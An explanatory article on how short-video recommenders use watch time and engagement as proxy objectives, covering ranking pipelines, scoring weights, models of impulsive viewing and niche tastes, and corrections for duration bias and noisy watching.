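# Watch time and engagement as proxy objectives in short-video recommenders

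## How a short-video feed turns watching into a ranking

A short-video feed is an endless stream of brief vertical clips, usually watched on a phone. TikTok made the format popular worldwide, and YouTube Shorts, Reels on Instagram and Facebook, and the Chinese app Kuaishou work in much the same way. Each clip starts automatically, without the viewer choosing it from a menu, and the viewer either keeps watching or swipes to the next one. A recommender system, the software that decides which clip comes next, orders the clips separately for each viewer.

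According to YouTube's *Recommendations* page, that software is meant to find videos people want to watch "and that will give them value". Servers can't record value, so the ranking maximises a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers or users care about. In short video the leading proxy is watch time, the number of seconds a viewer spends on one video. Platforms combine it with other engagement, such as liking, sharing, commenting and returning to the app.

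### From the whole library to the next clip

Scoring every video on a platform with a large model at every swipe would take far too much computation, so engineers usually split the work into stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a two-stage version in which one model generates candidates and another ranks them. Candidate retrieval is rough and takes little computation. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (updated June 2026), the software collects reels from accounts the viewer follows, reels similar to those the viewer recently interacted with, and reels from similar accounts. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to roughly 10 to 100. Kuaishou has more candidates at the ranking stage, about 500 per request, according to *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues,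 2025).

Larger models then predict what this viewer would do with each candidate. At Kuaishou the predictions include the seconds watched and the probabilities of finishing the clip, liking it, commenting, sharing it and following its author. A formula merges the predictions into one score, and the system sorts the candidates by that score. TikTok adds a similarity check, which replaces a top-ranked video if, for example, it uses the same sound as another one nearby. It also applies a set of fixed rules, one of which keeps videos by account holders under 16 out of the feed.

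Then the app plays the clips and logs what happens. *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou uses such logs. Engineers clean them, convert each watch time into one or more labels (the target values that a model is trained to predict for each viewing), and train a single model on several labels together. One day of logs held 46.2 billion viewings by 345.5 million users. He and colleagues' ranking model trains continually on this kind of data, taking in over ten billion requests a day. Recommendations thus shape the behaviour that the model learns from next, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

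Recommenders are starting to move away from separate stages. Kuaishou's OneRec uses a single generative model to produce a list of videos directly. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), it costs about a tenth as much to run as the staged design. In the week-long live test in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model on its own matched the existing system, with time in the app up 0.01% on one Kuaishou feed and 0.06% on another. YouTube has launched *PLUM* (2025), which adapts a pre-trained language model to retrieve candidates. Kuaishou still judged OneRec mainly by time spent in the app, along with a seven-day retention measure.

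### Why watch time dominates

When viewers choose a video from a page of thumbnails, a recommender can learn from their click. An autoplay feed starts each clip whether or not the viewer wants it, so there is no click to learn from. Engineers instead use implicit feedback, which they infer from behaviour, especially how long the viewer stayed before swiping. They can also use explicit feedback, which viewers give deliberately through likes, "Not interested" taps and survey answers.

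Viewers rarely give explicit feedback. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of 40.8 billion pairings of a viewer with a video, collected over six months from the Russian social network VK. Viewers liked the video in about 2.9% of pairings, shared it in 0.6% and disliked it in about 0.03%. Watch time, which averaged about 21 seconds including repeat viewings, is recorded for every pairing, so it gives a model a graded number to learn from each time, whereas likes alone would give it one positive example in 35.

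Early swipes are also informative, and they are common. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) draws on the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, 9.2 million views in all. These users left 55% of recommended videos before the end, mostly before the halfway point. The sample is small and includes only people willing to donate their data, so the exact percentage may not hold for TikTok users in general.

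Engineers at Google and Kuaishou both say they rely on watch time because explicit feedback is scarce. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on YouTube Shorts, warns that a long watch may reflect enjoyment or passivity, and a short one may reflect dislike or quick satisfaction. The platforms' own decisions also affect how much explicit feedback they get. PPC Land reports that YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart in June 2026. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice to users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

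### The scoring formula

In its general form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ

Each p is a prediction about one behaviour, and each w is the weight that the platform puts on that behaviour.

Suppose the system predicts that a viewer will watch video A for 20 seconds and has a 2% chance of liking it. For video B, it predicts 12 seconds and an 8% chance. If each second counts for one point and each like for 100, A scores 20 + 100 × 0.02 = 22 and B scores 12 + 100 × 0.08 = 20, so A plays next. B overtakes A once the weight on likes exceeds about 133. At a weight of 200, for example, A scores 24 and B scores 28, so B plays next.

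The predictions are the same in both cases, but the judgement about how many seconds of watching a like is worth differs. Viewing data alone cannot settle that judgement. Engineers can tune the weights with an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a system on live users, but somebody still has to decide which outcome determines the better version.

Formulas used in practice are more complicated than this one. *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on short-video search, applies a logarithm to each prediction before weighting it, so that quantities on large scales do not dominate the others, and lets the weights vary with the user and the query. The Kuaishou formula that He and colleagues set out to replace multiplies its terms instead of adding them. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum of logarithms without changing the order of the videos, so the difference is smaller than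 it might seem. Kuaishou's staff set both the function and its parameters by hand. YouTube's engineers also tuned the weights by hand in the 2019 ranking system that KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) summarises.

The best evidence about TikTok is a leaked document that a New York Times columnist described in 2021. TikTok confirmed its authenticity, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*. The document's formula adds four products, one each for liking, commenting, playing time and playing at all. Each product multiplies a term marked P or E by a term marked V. These terms most naturally read as predictions and values, which would make the formula a weighted sum of predictions, but the Times did not define the symbols. The passage Gizmodo quotes from the document also calls the equation "highly simplified".

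He and colleagues also show the trade-off between watch time and other engagement at full scale. Their new ranker adjusts the weights on its training objectives as it learns. In live tests against the old formula, a variant with fixed weights raised watch time by 1.7%, but comments and shares fell by 7 to 8%. The full version would have looked worse on watch time alone, which rose by 1.5%, but comments and shares also rose a little.

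### From clicks to watch time

YouTube adopted watch time because its earlier proxy, clicks, rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it changed first its suggested videos and then its search results to favour viewing time. YouTube later recalled that views immediately fell by 20%, a loss the company accepted. Its announcement stated the assumption behind the new proxy: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". The post also reported that some creators were already shortening their videos to raise the share that viewers watched, while others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not work.

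The 2016 system of Covington and Adams turned the policy into a training method. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the system aimed to maximise expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video to one viewer). It used weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression learns from yes-or-no examples and estimates the odds of a yes, which are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. Here a yes is a click. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains that each clicked impression is weighted in training by its watch time, and each unclicked one by 1.

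If 1,000 similar impressions bring 50 clicks, each followed by 100 seconds of watching, the clicked impressions have a total weight of 50 × 100 = 5,000 and the unclicked ones a total weight of 950. The learned odds are then 5,000 / 950, or about 5.3, while the true average is 5,000 / 1,000, or 5 seconds per impression. In general, with N impressions, k clicks and a total watch time of T, the odds are T / (N − k). This is close to the average, T / N, when k is small relative to N, so the model's odds can serve directly as a forecast of watch time in seconds.

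The approximation works only when clicks are rare. In an autoplay feed nearly every impression plays, so if a play counts as a yes, k approaches N, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the odds no longer give a useful estimate. Short-video systems need other targets, such as watch time in seconds, the completion ratio (watch time divided by video length) or a viewing's rank among comparable viewings.

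The move away from clicks is a clear example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Clicks were a tolerable sign of interest until creators had a reason to chase them. Creators can chase likes too, and the leaked TikTok document describes a penalty for videos that explicitly ask for them. Watch time can also be a poor sign of interest. In a September 2026 interview, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes.

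Even if nobody cheats, a ranker that picks the videos with the longest predicted watch times from several hundred candidates will tend to pick ones whose watch time is high for reasons unrelated to value, such as their length.

### What the platforms disclose

YouTube no longer presents watch time as its goal. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". The current help page for creators says YouTube aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. The page for viewers lists the main signals as watch and search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, two kinds of negative feedback, and surveys used to gauge "satisfaction, not just watch time". Beaupré said in the same interview that no single metric is a good indicator of value, and that the weights vary by person,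 device and moment. He gave no figures, and the interviewer was a YouTube employee.

TikTok lists the behaviours it predicts: liking, sharing, commenting, following, finishing, skipping, marking a video "Not interested", and spending "a certain amount of time" on it. Meta gives more detail. Its description of Facebook Reels names ten significant predictions, with viewing time at the top. Seven are about opening, watching or continuing to watch, two are about requests to hide or reduce content, and one is about likes. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* includes the chance that a viewer will leave within three seconds, and the chance that they will watch more of a reel than 95% of the people who watched reels of the same length. The second prediction partly addresses duration bias, the distortion that a video's length introduces into watch time.

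TikTok and Meta publish no weights with these lists, so the lists show which predictions exist but not how much each one matters. Outsiders have tried to work out the weights from the feeds. The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts in 2021 and concluded that time spent on a video, repeat viewings and pauses counted most. A similar academic audit, cited by Zannettou and colleagues, found that following an account had the strongest influence. Both findings are inferred from the videos that test accounts received, and differences in how those accounts behaved could easily explain the disagreement.

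### What "user interests" can mean

Companies and researchers say that these systems serve users' interests, which can mean at least three things: what people watch, what they say they want, and what benefits them. Watch time measures what people watch. Surveys ask people what they want; Meta, for example, asks Reels viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?" (PPC Land, 2026). A feed's ordinary logs don't measure whether the videos benefit the people who watch them.

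What people watch, what they say satisfies them and what benefits them can differ, as YouTube's own account of its system shows. One of the people who built the system describes staying up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language, which is watching without much benefit. In the same post, YouTube acknowledges that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it does not want to recommend them. That decision puts the company's view of what is good for viewers or society ahead of a viewer's stated satisfaction, and no formula based on engagement could have made it.

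Research papers often leave the meaning of "interest" open. Zhang and colleagues write that their method uses watch time to discover users' "real interests", and they report greater engagement with the app as the benefit. An interest in this sense is roughly what a person would watch once the distortions in the measurement were removed. It could be real even if the person would neither ask for such videos nor benefit from seeing them.

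## Why maximising engagement can leave viewers worse off

Even a recommender that predicted everyone's viewing perfectly could choose feeds that do viewers little good. Suppose a viewer continues to the next video with probability q after each one, so an average session lasts 1/(1 − q) videos. Each video has some value to the viewer but takes time they could spend on something else.

On Feed A, q is 0.95 and a session averages 20 videos. Each video is worth 0.3 to the viewer but takes time worth 0.4, so the session's net value is 20 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −2. On Feed B, q is 0.8 and a session averages five videos. Each is worth 1 and also takes time worth 0.4, so the session's net value is 5 × (1 − 0.4) = +3. A system that maximises engagement will choose Feed A because its sessions are four times as long.

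Economists often assume that people's choices show what they want (revealed preference). If that holds here, Feed A's viewers would not watch 20 videos that left them worse off, so they must be getting more out of the videos than the example assumes.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will move it out of reach, and the host can't tell which by looking at the bowl. Similarly, the platform's managers in their model want users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay, so the harm comes from misreading behaviour and would arise even without advertising revenue.

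Each viewer in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, the video just watched appeals to the impulsive self, and the viewer carries on without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video it still wants more with probability q. (Here q covers only the reflective self's wishes, whereas in the two-feed example it covered every reason for continuing.) Watching each video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the viewer could be doing.

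While the reflective self is still interested, the viewer watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that the viewer would like to leave, but can do so only when a video fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two stretches together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

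expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Feed A could be a session of this kind. If the reflective self wants six videos worth 1 each (q = 5/6) and the viewer then drifts through 14 more worth nothing (p = 14/15), the average value is 0.3 per video and the total is −2, as before.

The model also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and foresees the drifting. A viewer who expects to lose 2 stays away, so Feed A can hold only people who misjudge it or who arrive without deciding to, for example through a clip someone sent them. But the engagement-maximising system can choose the worse feed even when neither feed causes a loss. If Feed A's videos were worth 0.41 each, a session would bring a net gain of 0.2. Viewers would keep coming, and the system would still choose Feed A over a feed that brings them 3.

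### What session length reveals

The table shows what happens when Feed B's videos become more appealing to the impulsive self and everything else stays the same. Kleinberg and colleagues call this appeal "moreishness".

| Moreishness (p) | Expected session, in videos | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +3.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +2.6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | +1.4 |
| 0.88 | 12.3 | +0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the viewer stays away) |

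An engineer who ran A/B tests down this table would record one improvement after another until viewers stopped using the platform entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only moreishness varies, users get no net benefit at the point of maximum engagement.

Sessions can also lengthen for good reasons. If Feed B held the reflective self's interest for nine videos instead of five, with no moreishness, the session would again last nine videos, but the benefit would be 5.4 instead of 1.4. A platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

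Videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose each video's value rises from 1 towards 1.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The benefit climbs from 3 to a peak of 3.9 at p = 0.6, where sessions last 6.5 videos. It then falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 18 videos. Maximising engagement therefore helps viewers at first and later harms them, but the session data don't show when this change occurs.

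### When engagement and benefit agree

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the engaging content must either be more moreish or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while offering less per video. The second case can arise even when the viewer has no impulsive self and acts sensibly throughout. A viewer who wants to fix a tap might learn how from two good clips worth 3 each, for a net benefit of 5.2, or from ten thin ones worth 0.5 each, which produce more engagement but a net benefit of only 1.

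A second theorem gives conditions under which engagement is a good proxy. If p is never above α, and the average value of the available content always lies within β of some level v₀, then maximising engagement costs the viewer at most

2β × T + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the session length under the most beneficial content. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 1 and T at 5, the shortfall is at most about 0.56, which is modest next to a benefit of 3. If α is 0.8, the bound rises to 4.7, more than the whole benefit, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

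Kleinberg and colleagues compare content that meets these conditions to salad and content that doesn't to junk food. In their model, autoplay pushes a feed towards junk food because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to take over. Having to pick the next video from a page interrupts the impulsive self, although the thumbnails may tempt it again. The model therefore implies that short-video feeds are more exposed to the problem than sites where viewers choose each video, but they did not estimate p, q or v for any real platform.

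### How well the assumptions fit a short-video feed

The model equates a person's true interest with the judgement of their reflective self, a philosophical choice that someone could reject if they think an aimless hour on the sofa needs no justification. The model also assumes that viewers can forecast how a session will go, that their tastes stay fixed, and that videos are independent draws from an unchanging pool. It leaves out habit formation and the possibility that recommendations change what people want. Interest in the model ends all at once, but this simplification is harmless because viewers behave in much the same way when interest fades gradually.

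Swiping is a bigger complication. The model assumes that every video takes the same amount of time, but Zannettou and colleagues found that TikTok users often swipe away early. A viewer who abandons a dull clip after two seconds loses very little. Still, 50 quick swipes take time, and a recommender can use each one to find something more appealing.

Viewers might also use swipes to teach the system what they really want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to work out what this would take. The reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm learns from which items the user accepts. Suppose a tempting item holds someone for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for five. The user has to turn down the tempting item more than three times in four before showing the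 rewarding one produces more engagement.

Each time viewers refuse a video, they give up a small pleasure now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its objective. Even a small signal that takes some effort to send, such as an extra click, makes steering much easier. A "Not interested" button could provide this signal if the platform gave it enough weight.

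*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) shows why simply recommending the most worthwhile videos can fail. In the paper's model, people choose by a weighted mix of an item's "enrichment", or lasting value, and its "temptation", or immediate appeal. They pass over a worthwhile but unappealing item for whatever else they could be doing, so they don't benefit from it. One of the three authors, for example, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

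In this model, the best recommendation therefore depends on what the viewer would otherwise do. It should be tempting enough to compete with doomscrolling if that is how the viewer would spend the evening, but it may be best to recommend nothing to a student who is avoiding exam revision. Anwar and colleagues say their results suit YouTube and Netflix better than feeds where people consume a recommended item almost instantly. Short-video feeds are closer to the latter because they autoplay.

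### Popular videos and niche tastes

Engagement can also be a poor proxy for viewers' welfare when viewers always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this case. At each visit the platform offers two items, and the user takes the better one or does something else. Most users prefer popular items, but a small minority gets far more value from niche ones. The platform does not know at first which group a user belongs to and can learn this only from users' choices. Besbes and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy that maximises engagement is to recommend popular items every time.

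Maximising engagement can leave viewers worse off because each choice counts once, however much the viewer cares about it. In an invented example, 990 of 1,000 viewers like only popular videos and ten have a niche taste. When the platform offers two popular videos, 90% of each group watches one. When it replaces one of them with a niche video, 85% of the majority still watch the popular video, and all ten of the others watch the niche one. A popular video is worth 1 to anyone who watches it, and the niche video is worth 100 to each of the ten. A platform that maximises engagement would offer two popular videos, which get 900 views instead of about 852, even though including the niche video would raise the total value to viewers from 900 to about 1,842.

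Offering everyone one video of each kind for a single round loses 49.5 views among the majority and gains one among the ten, a net loss of 48.5. From then on the platform can recognise the ten and give them niche videos, which brings in one extra view per round. If the platform values each round at 95% of the one before, the later views are worth only 19 in total, so it is better off never finding out who the ten are. Viewers then get a total benefit of 900 per round from the popular videos, compared with the 1,891 they would have got from a tailored feed.

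A more patient platform would explore in this example. If it valued each round at 99% of the one before, the later views would be worth 99. But if the minority were only one viewer in 1,000, and a niche video were worth 1,000 to that viewer, the later views would be worth 9.9 against an initial loss of nearly 50. The popular policy would still forgo more than half of the available benefit. Unless a platform weighs the distant future equally with the present, a small enough minority will not be worth finding for the sake of engagement.

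Besbes and colleagues propose a policy called PEAR, which starts with a mix of popular and niche items and adapts to what each user picks. In the ten-viewer example with the 95% weighting, exploring for one round and then tailoring the feed would reduce total engagement by about 0.16% and more than double the total benefit. Engagement falls only slightly because the majority still has a popular video to choose while the platform learns. As the platform gives more weight to future rounds, PEAR comes close to the best achievable engagement and utility.

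It is unclear how much of this applies to short-video feeds, because they play one clip at a time. A niche clip therefore takes the place of a popular one, although a bored viewer can swipe to the next clip. Watch time also gives more information than a yes-or-no choice, since people may watch a video they love for longer, but one viewing of a 30-second clip can't register much more than 30 seconds, however much the viewer values it. The large losses in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* also depend on a tiny group caring enormously about niche content. A group that cares only a little more than everyone else loses little under the popular policy.

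By contrast, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) models Netflix and finds that better predictions raise engagement. They move some users' recommendations from a popular default to the title that suits them best. Being recommended makes a title slightly more attractive, which is enough to persuade some people who would otherwise have watched nothing. The two results are compatible because the Netflix model takes the better information as given, while the platform in Besbes and colleagues' model has to give up views to get it.

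### The case for trusting what people watch

The main argument for engagement is that viewers give up time to watch. Someone who spends ten minutes on cookery clips has given up those minutes, but can say they would prefer documentaries without giving up anything. Cunningham (2023), a former platform data scientist, writes in the essay *Ranking by Engagement* that hard-headed engineers often argue that users reveal their preferences through engagement and that judging quality for them is paternalistic. Non-profits have to care about engagement too. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* points out that nobody uses a system that produces no engagement, whether advertisers, subscribers or donors pay for it.

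Asking viewers what they want also has problems. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Participants had often found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" In Anwar and colleagues' model, temptation can affect ratings as well as choices, but they assume it affects ratings less because rating something usually takes more thought.

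Users' own answers don't always support critics of engagement, either. Cunningham writes that platforms have often been disappointed to find users fairly positive about content the platforms consider sensitive, such as nudity, bad language and hyper-partisan politics. A viewer who keeps watching such content may simply like it.

These points weaken the case for replacing watch time with surveys, but they do not make watch time a measure of benefit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewers can benefit greatly or hardly at all from a long session, however accurately they answer surveys. The revealed-preference defence is most convincing when viewers choose deliberately and can judge a video on the spot. Cunningham similarly argues that engagement works well for jokes and pictures, which people can mostly judge in the moment, and badly for factual claims, where the most intriguing version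 gets the most engagement whether or not it is true.

### Whether dissatisfied viewers leave

Platforms also have a commercial reason to care about satisfaction. Cunningham writes that company leaders care most about long-run retention, which they usually measure by the number of daily users, and would give up substantial engagement to increase it. If unhappy viewers leave, maximising engagement over a long enough period should also serve viewers' interests.

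In several formal models, a platform loses users or visits when its recommendations are poor. In *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), a user leaves after a single disliked recommendation, so the platform must plan every recommendation around satisfaction. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), interest declines during long use, and people visit less and less often if recommendations stay poor. A platform with such users can have a selfish reason to suggest breaks.

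Two live experiments described by Cunningham and colleagues support the idea, at least for low-quality content. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the level in a comparison group. When Facebook removed some of its quality adjustments for a random group of users, they were more active after a month, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years. Platforms typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and Kuaishou's live test of OneRec lasted one week. Tests that short would have got the long-term effect wrong in both experiments.

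Meta has tried to shorten the wait for retention data by asking people whether they intend to come back. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to this question predicted next-day return better than engagement signals did. Adding predicted answers to the ranking improved retention in a 14-day A/B test. A platform can therefore gain by using more than clicks and watch time, but returning the next day is still a behaviour, and is weak evidence of whether the visit did the person any good.

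Retention is a weak safeguard in Kleinberg and colleagues' model because a viewer keeps coming back until the expected benefit reaches zero. A platform could remove nearly all the feed's value before that viewer left. Real viewers have different alternatives, and those with the best ones would leave first, so longer sessions combined with fewer visitors would be a warning sign. Cunningham adds that removing sensitive content often hurts retention, so a platform that optimised only for retention might keep such content even if it did harm.

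Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that real users don't make an all-or-nothing decision about visiting. In their model, satisfaction affects how often users visit. An enjoyable but empty session encourages return visits only briefly, whereas a worthwhile one has a longer effect. Mathematically, that difference in timing is enough to separate impulse from benefit in a user's record of visits. They tested the method only on simulated data, and they leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning regardless of the experience.

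*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a paper by Netflix researchers, measures how much engagement the company's recommender adds. It states that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but it makes no precise claim about welfare because the effect on viewers can depend on why they chose a title.

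## How video length and idle viewing distort watch time

Suppose a viewer watches 9 seconds of a 10-second clip and then 15 seconds of a 60-second clip. The second clip has the longer watch time, but the first has the higher completion ratio, at 90% against 25%. For this viewer, a model trained on watch time would rank the two clips in the opposite order from a model trained on completion ratio.

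Watch time and completion ratio both depend on a video's length as well as the viewer's interest. Watch time favours long videos because short clips end sooner. Completion ratio favours short videos because the same few seconds of viewing make up a larger share of them. For example, someone who needs three seconds to judge a clip has by then seen 30% of a 10-second clip but only 5% of a 60-second one.

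Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) found in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* that watch time rose with video length in a sample of more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou. Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022) found the same in *DVR* for WeChat Channels, the short-video feed of the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The increase was less than proportional, so people watched a smaller share of longer clips on average.

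Part of the length effect is real, because an interesting long video holds people for longer than an interesting short one. A platform should account for this if it wants accurate forecasts. Bias arises when a ranker compares clips of different lengths only by seconds watched and treats longer watch time as greater interest.

### How models exaggerate the effect

Zheng and colleagues trained seven standard recommendation models to predict watch time on clips of 5 to 60 seconds. In all seven, predicted watch time rose more steeply with length than actual watch time did. Picking the videos with the highest predictions increased this skew toward longer clips. When two of the models ranked videos from held-out logs, 60-second clips made up 52% and 56% of the recommendations, while clips under 20 seconds made up less than 1.5%.

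The models had learned little beyond video length. The best of them collected 206 seconds of watch time from its top-ranked videos, compared with 203 for a rule that put the longest videos first for everyone and 117 for a random order. The models did slightly better at avoiding videos that viewers had left within two seconds, but recommended only 7 to 9% fewer of these than the random order did.

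These were offline tests with watch time as the only objective, so a live feed that also weighs likes and shares should be less skewed. Zhan and colleagues do report that Kuaishou showed viewers progressively longer videos over 11 months, which they attribute to the goal of maximising watch time. But their chart omits the absolute numbers, and creators may have uploaded longer videos.

### Comparing clips of the same length

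Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to compare each view only with other views of clips of about the same length, in groups one second wide. They call the result watch-time gain:

watch-time gain = (watch time − average for that length) / standard deviation for that length

Suppose viewers watch 10-second clips for an average of 6.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and 60-second clips for an average of 25 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20. The 9-second view then has a gain of (9 − 6.5)/2.5 = +1, and the 15-second view has a gain of (15 − 25)/20 = −0.5. The viewer watched the short clip for longer than average and the long clip for less time than average.

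When the two models were trained to predict this gain instead of raw watch time, the share of recommendations going to 60-second clips fell to about 19%, and the share for clips under 20 seconds rose to about 9%. The full DVR method also removes length from the model's inputs. It trains a second model to predict length from the main model's score, and penalises the main model when that prediction is accurate. Most of the improvement came from replacing raw watch time with the gain as the training label.

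On the WeChat data, DVR raised the average watch-time gain of the top ten videos from 0.02–0.03 to 0.13–0.15. An average view scores zero, so the original models had barely beaten chance. But DVR trains on watch-time gain, so it should be expected to do well on that measure. A somewhat more independent check is the number of recommended videos that viewers had left within two seconds, which fell by about 7% on the WeChat data and by 10 to 18% on data from Kuaishou. Zheng and colleagues did not run a live test.

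Watch-time gain also assumes that viewers like short and long clips equally often. If they liked 80% of the 60-second clips and 20% of the 10-second ones, an average clip of either length would still score zero. Zhan and colleagues' method, which adjusts watch time by rank within length groups, relies on a similar assumption.

### Seconds spent deciding

People also spend time on videos they turn out not to like. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, use the term noisy watching for the time before a viewer realises that a video doesn't interest them. They found that average watch time was well above zero, and rose with video length, in Kuaishou views where people had used a negative-feedback button. They suggest that longer videos have longer openings, so viewers take longer to decide whether they are interested.

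A few idle seconds may affect later recommendations. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compares automated sessions that left every clip after three seconds with sessions that watched relevant clips for longer. Differences of 3 to 60 seconds led to large shifts in the recommendations, which persisted 50 videos later. The experiment did not separate hesitation from interest, so the effect of idle seconds is an inference.

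To separate the two kinds of watching, Zhao and colleagues treat interest as a yes-or-no state. Let r be the probability that a viewer is interested in a particular video. For videos of that length, let I be the average watch time of interested viewers and U the average watch time of uninterested ones. Then:

expected watch time = r × I + (1 − r) × U

Suppose viewers watch a 10-second clip for an average of 10 seconds if they are interested and 3 seconds if they are not, and a 60-second clip for 40 seconds if they are interested and 10 if they are not. A viewer with an 80% chance of being interested in the short clip will watch it for 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 seconds on average. If the same viewer has a 20% chance of being interested in the long clip, the expected watch time is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 seconds. A ranker that maximises watch time would play the long clip, even though half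 of its expected watch time comes from uninterested viewing.

### How large the error can be

A simple way to turn watch time into an interest score between 0 and 1 is to divide it by M, the longest watch time in the data. Zhao and colleagues show that the gap between this score and the true probability r is at most:

r × (M − I)/M + (1 − r) × U/M

The first term is the error from duration bias, and the second is the error from noisy watching. If M is 60 seconds, the short clip in the example scores 8.6/60 = 0.14 when the true probability is 0.8. Duration bias causes nearly all of this error. The long clip scores 0.27 when the true probability is 0.2, and noisy watching contributes more than duration bias does, 0.13 against 0.07.

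Duration bias makes the score too low and noisy watching makes it too high, so the two errors partly cancel. For the long clip, the net error is 0.07. Removing only the duration error would leave an error of 0.13, so correcting for length without also correcting for noisy watching can make some labels worse.

### Estimating interest from the two averages

The logs don't record who was interested, so Zhao and colleagues infer I and U from the spread of watch times. On Kuaishou, views of clips of one particular length, such as 30 seconds, cluster around two peaks. The researchers fit two overlapping bell curves to the views at each length, taking the centre of the lower curve as U and the centre of the higher one as I. They then smooth the estimates across neighbouring lengths, giving more weight to lengths with more views. Rearranging the formula for expected watch time gives the corrected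 score for a view of w seconds:

corrected score = (w − U)/(I − U)

With the same averages as before, the 9-second view of the short clip scores (9 − 3)/(10 − 3) = 0.86, and the 15-second view of the long one scores (15 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 0.17. Completion ratio also ranks the short clip's view higher, but it fails when someone leaves the short clip after three seconds. That view has a completion ratio of 30%, higher than the long clip's 25%, but its corrected score is 0. Completion ratio ranks interest reliably only if I and U both grow in exact proportion to length, and in the Kuaishou data they don't.

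Errors in the estimates of I and U matter most when the two are close. An error in U mainly affects short views, while an error in I mainly affects long ones. A second version of the score therefore replaces each time t in the formula with e^(αt). A positive α makes the score less sensitive to errors in U, and a negative α makes it less sensitive to errors in I. With this change, the score no longer equals the true probability, even when both averages are right.

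### How well the correction worked

Zhao and colleagues trained the same models on different labels and measured how often each model ranked a view that showed interest above a view by the same person that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the results for one model, DeepFM.

| Training label | Kuaishou data | WeChat data |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Completion ratio | 0.628 | 0.531 |
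| Watch-time gain | 0.635 | 0.542 |
| Watch-time gain, with views under 5 seconds set to zero | 0.647 | 0.544 |
| Corrected score | 0.653 | 0.551 |
| Corrected score, exponential version | 0.656 | 0.555 |

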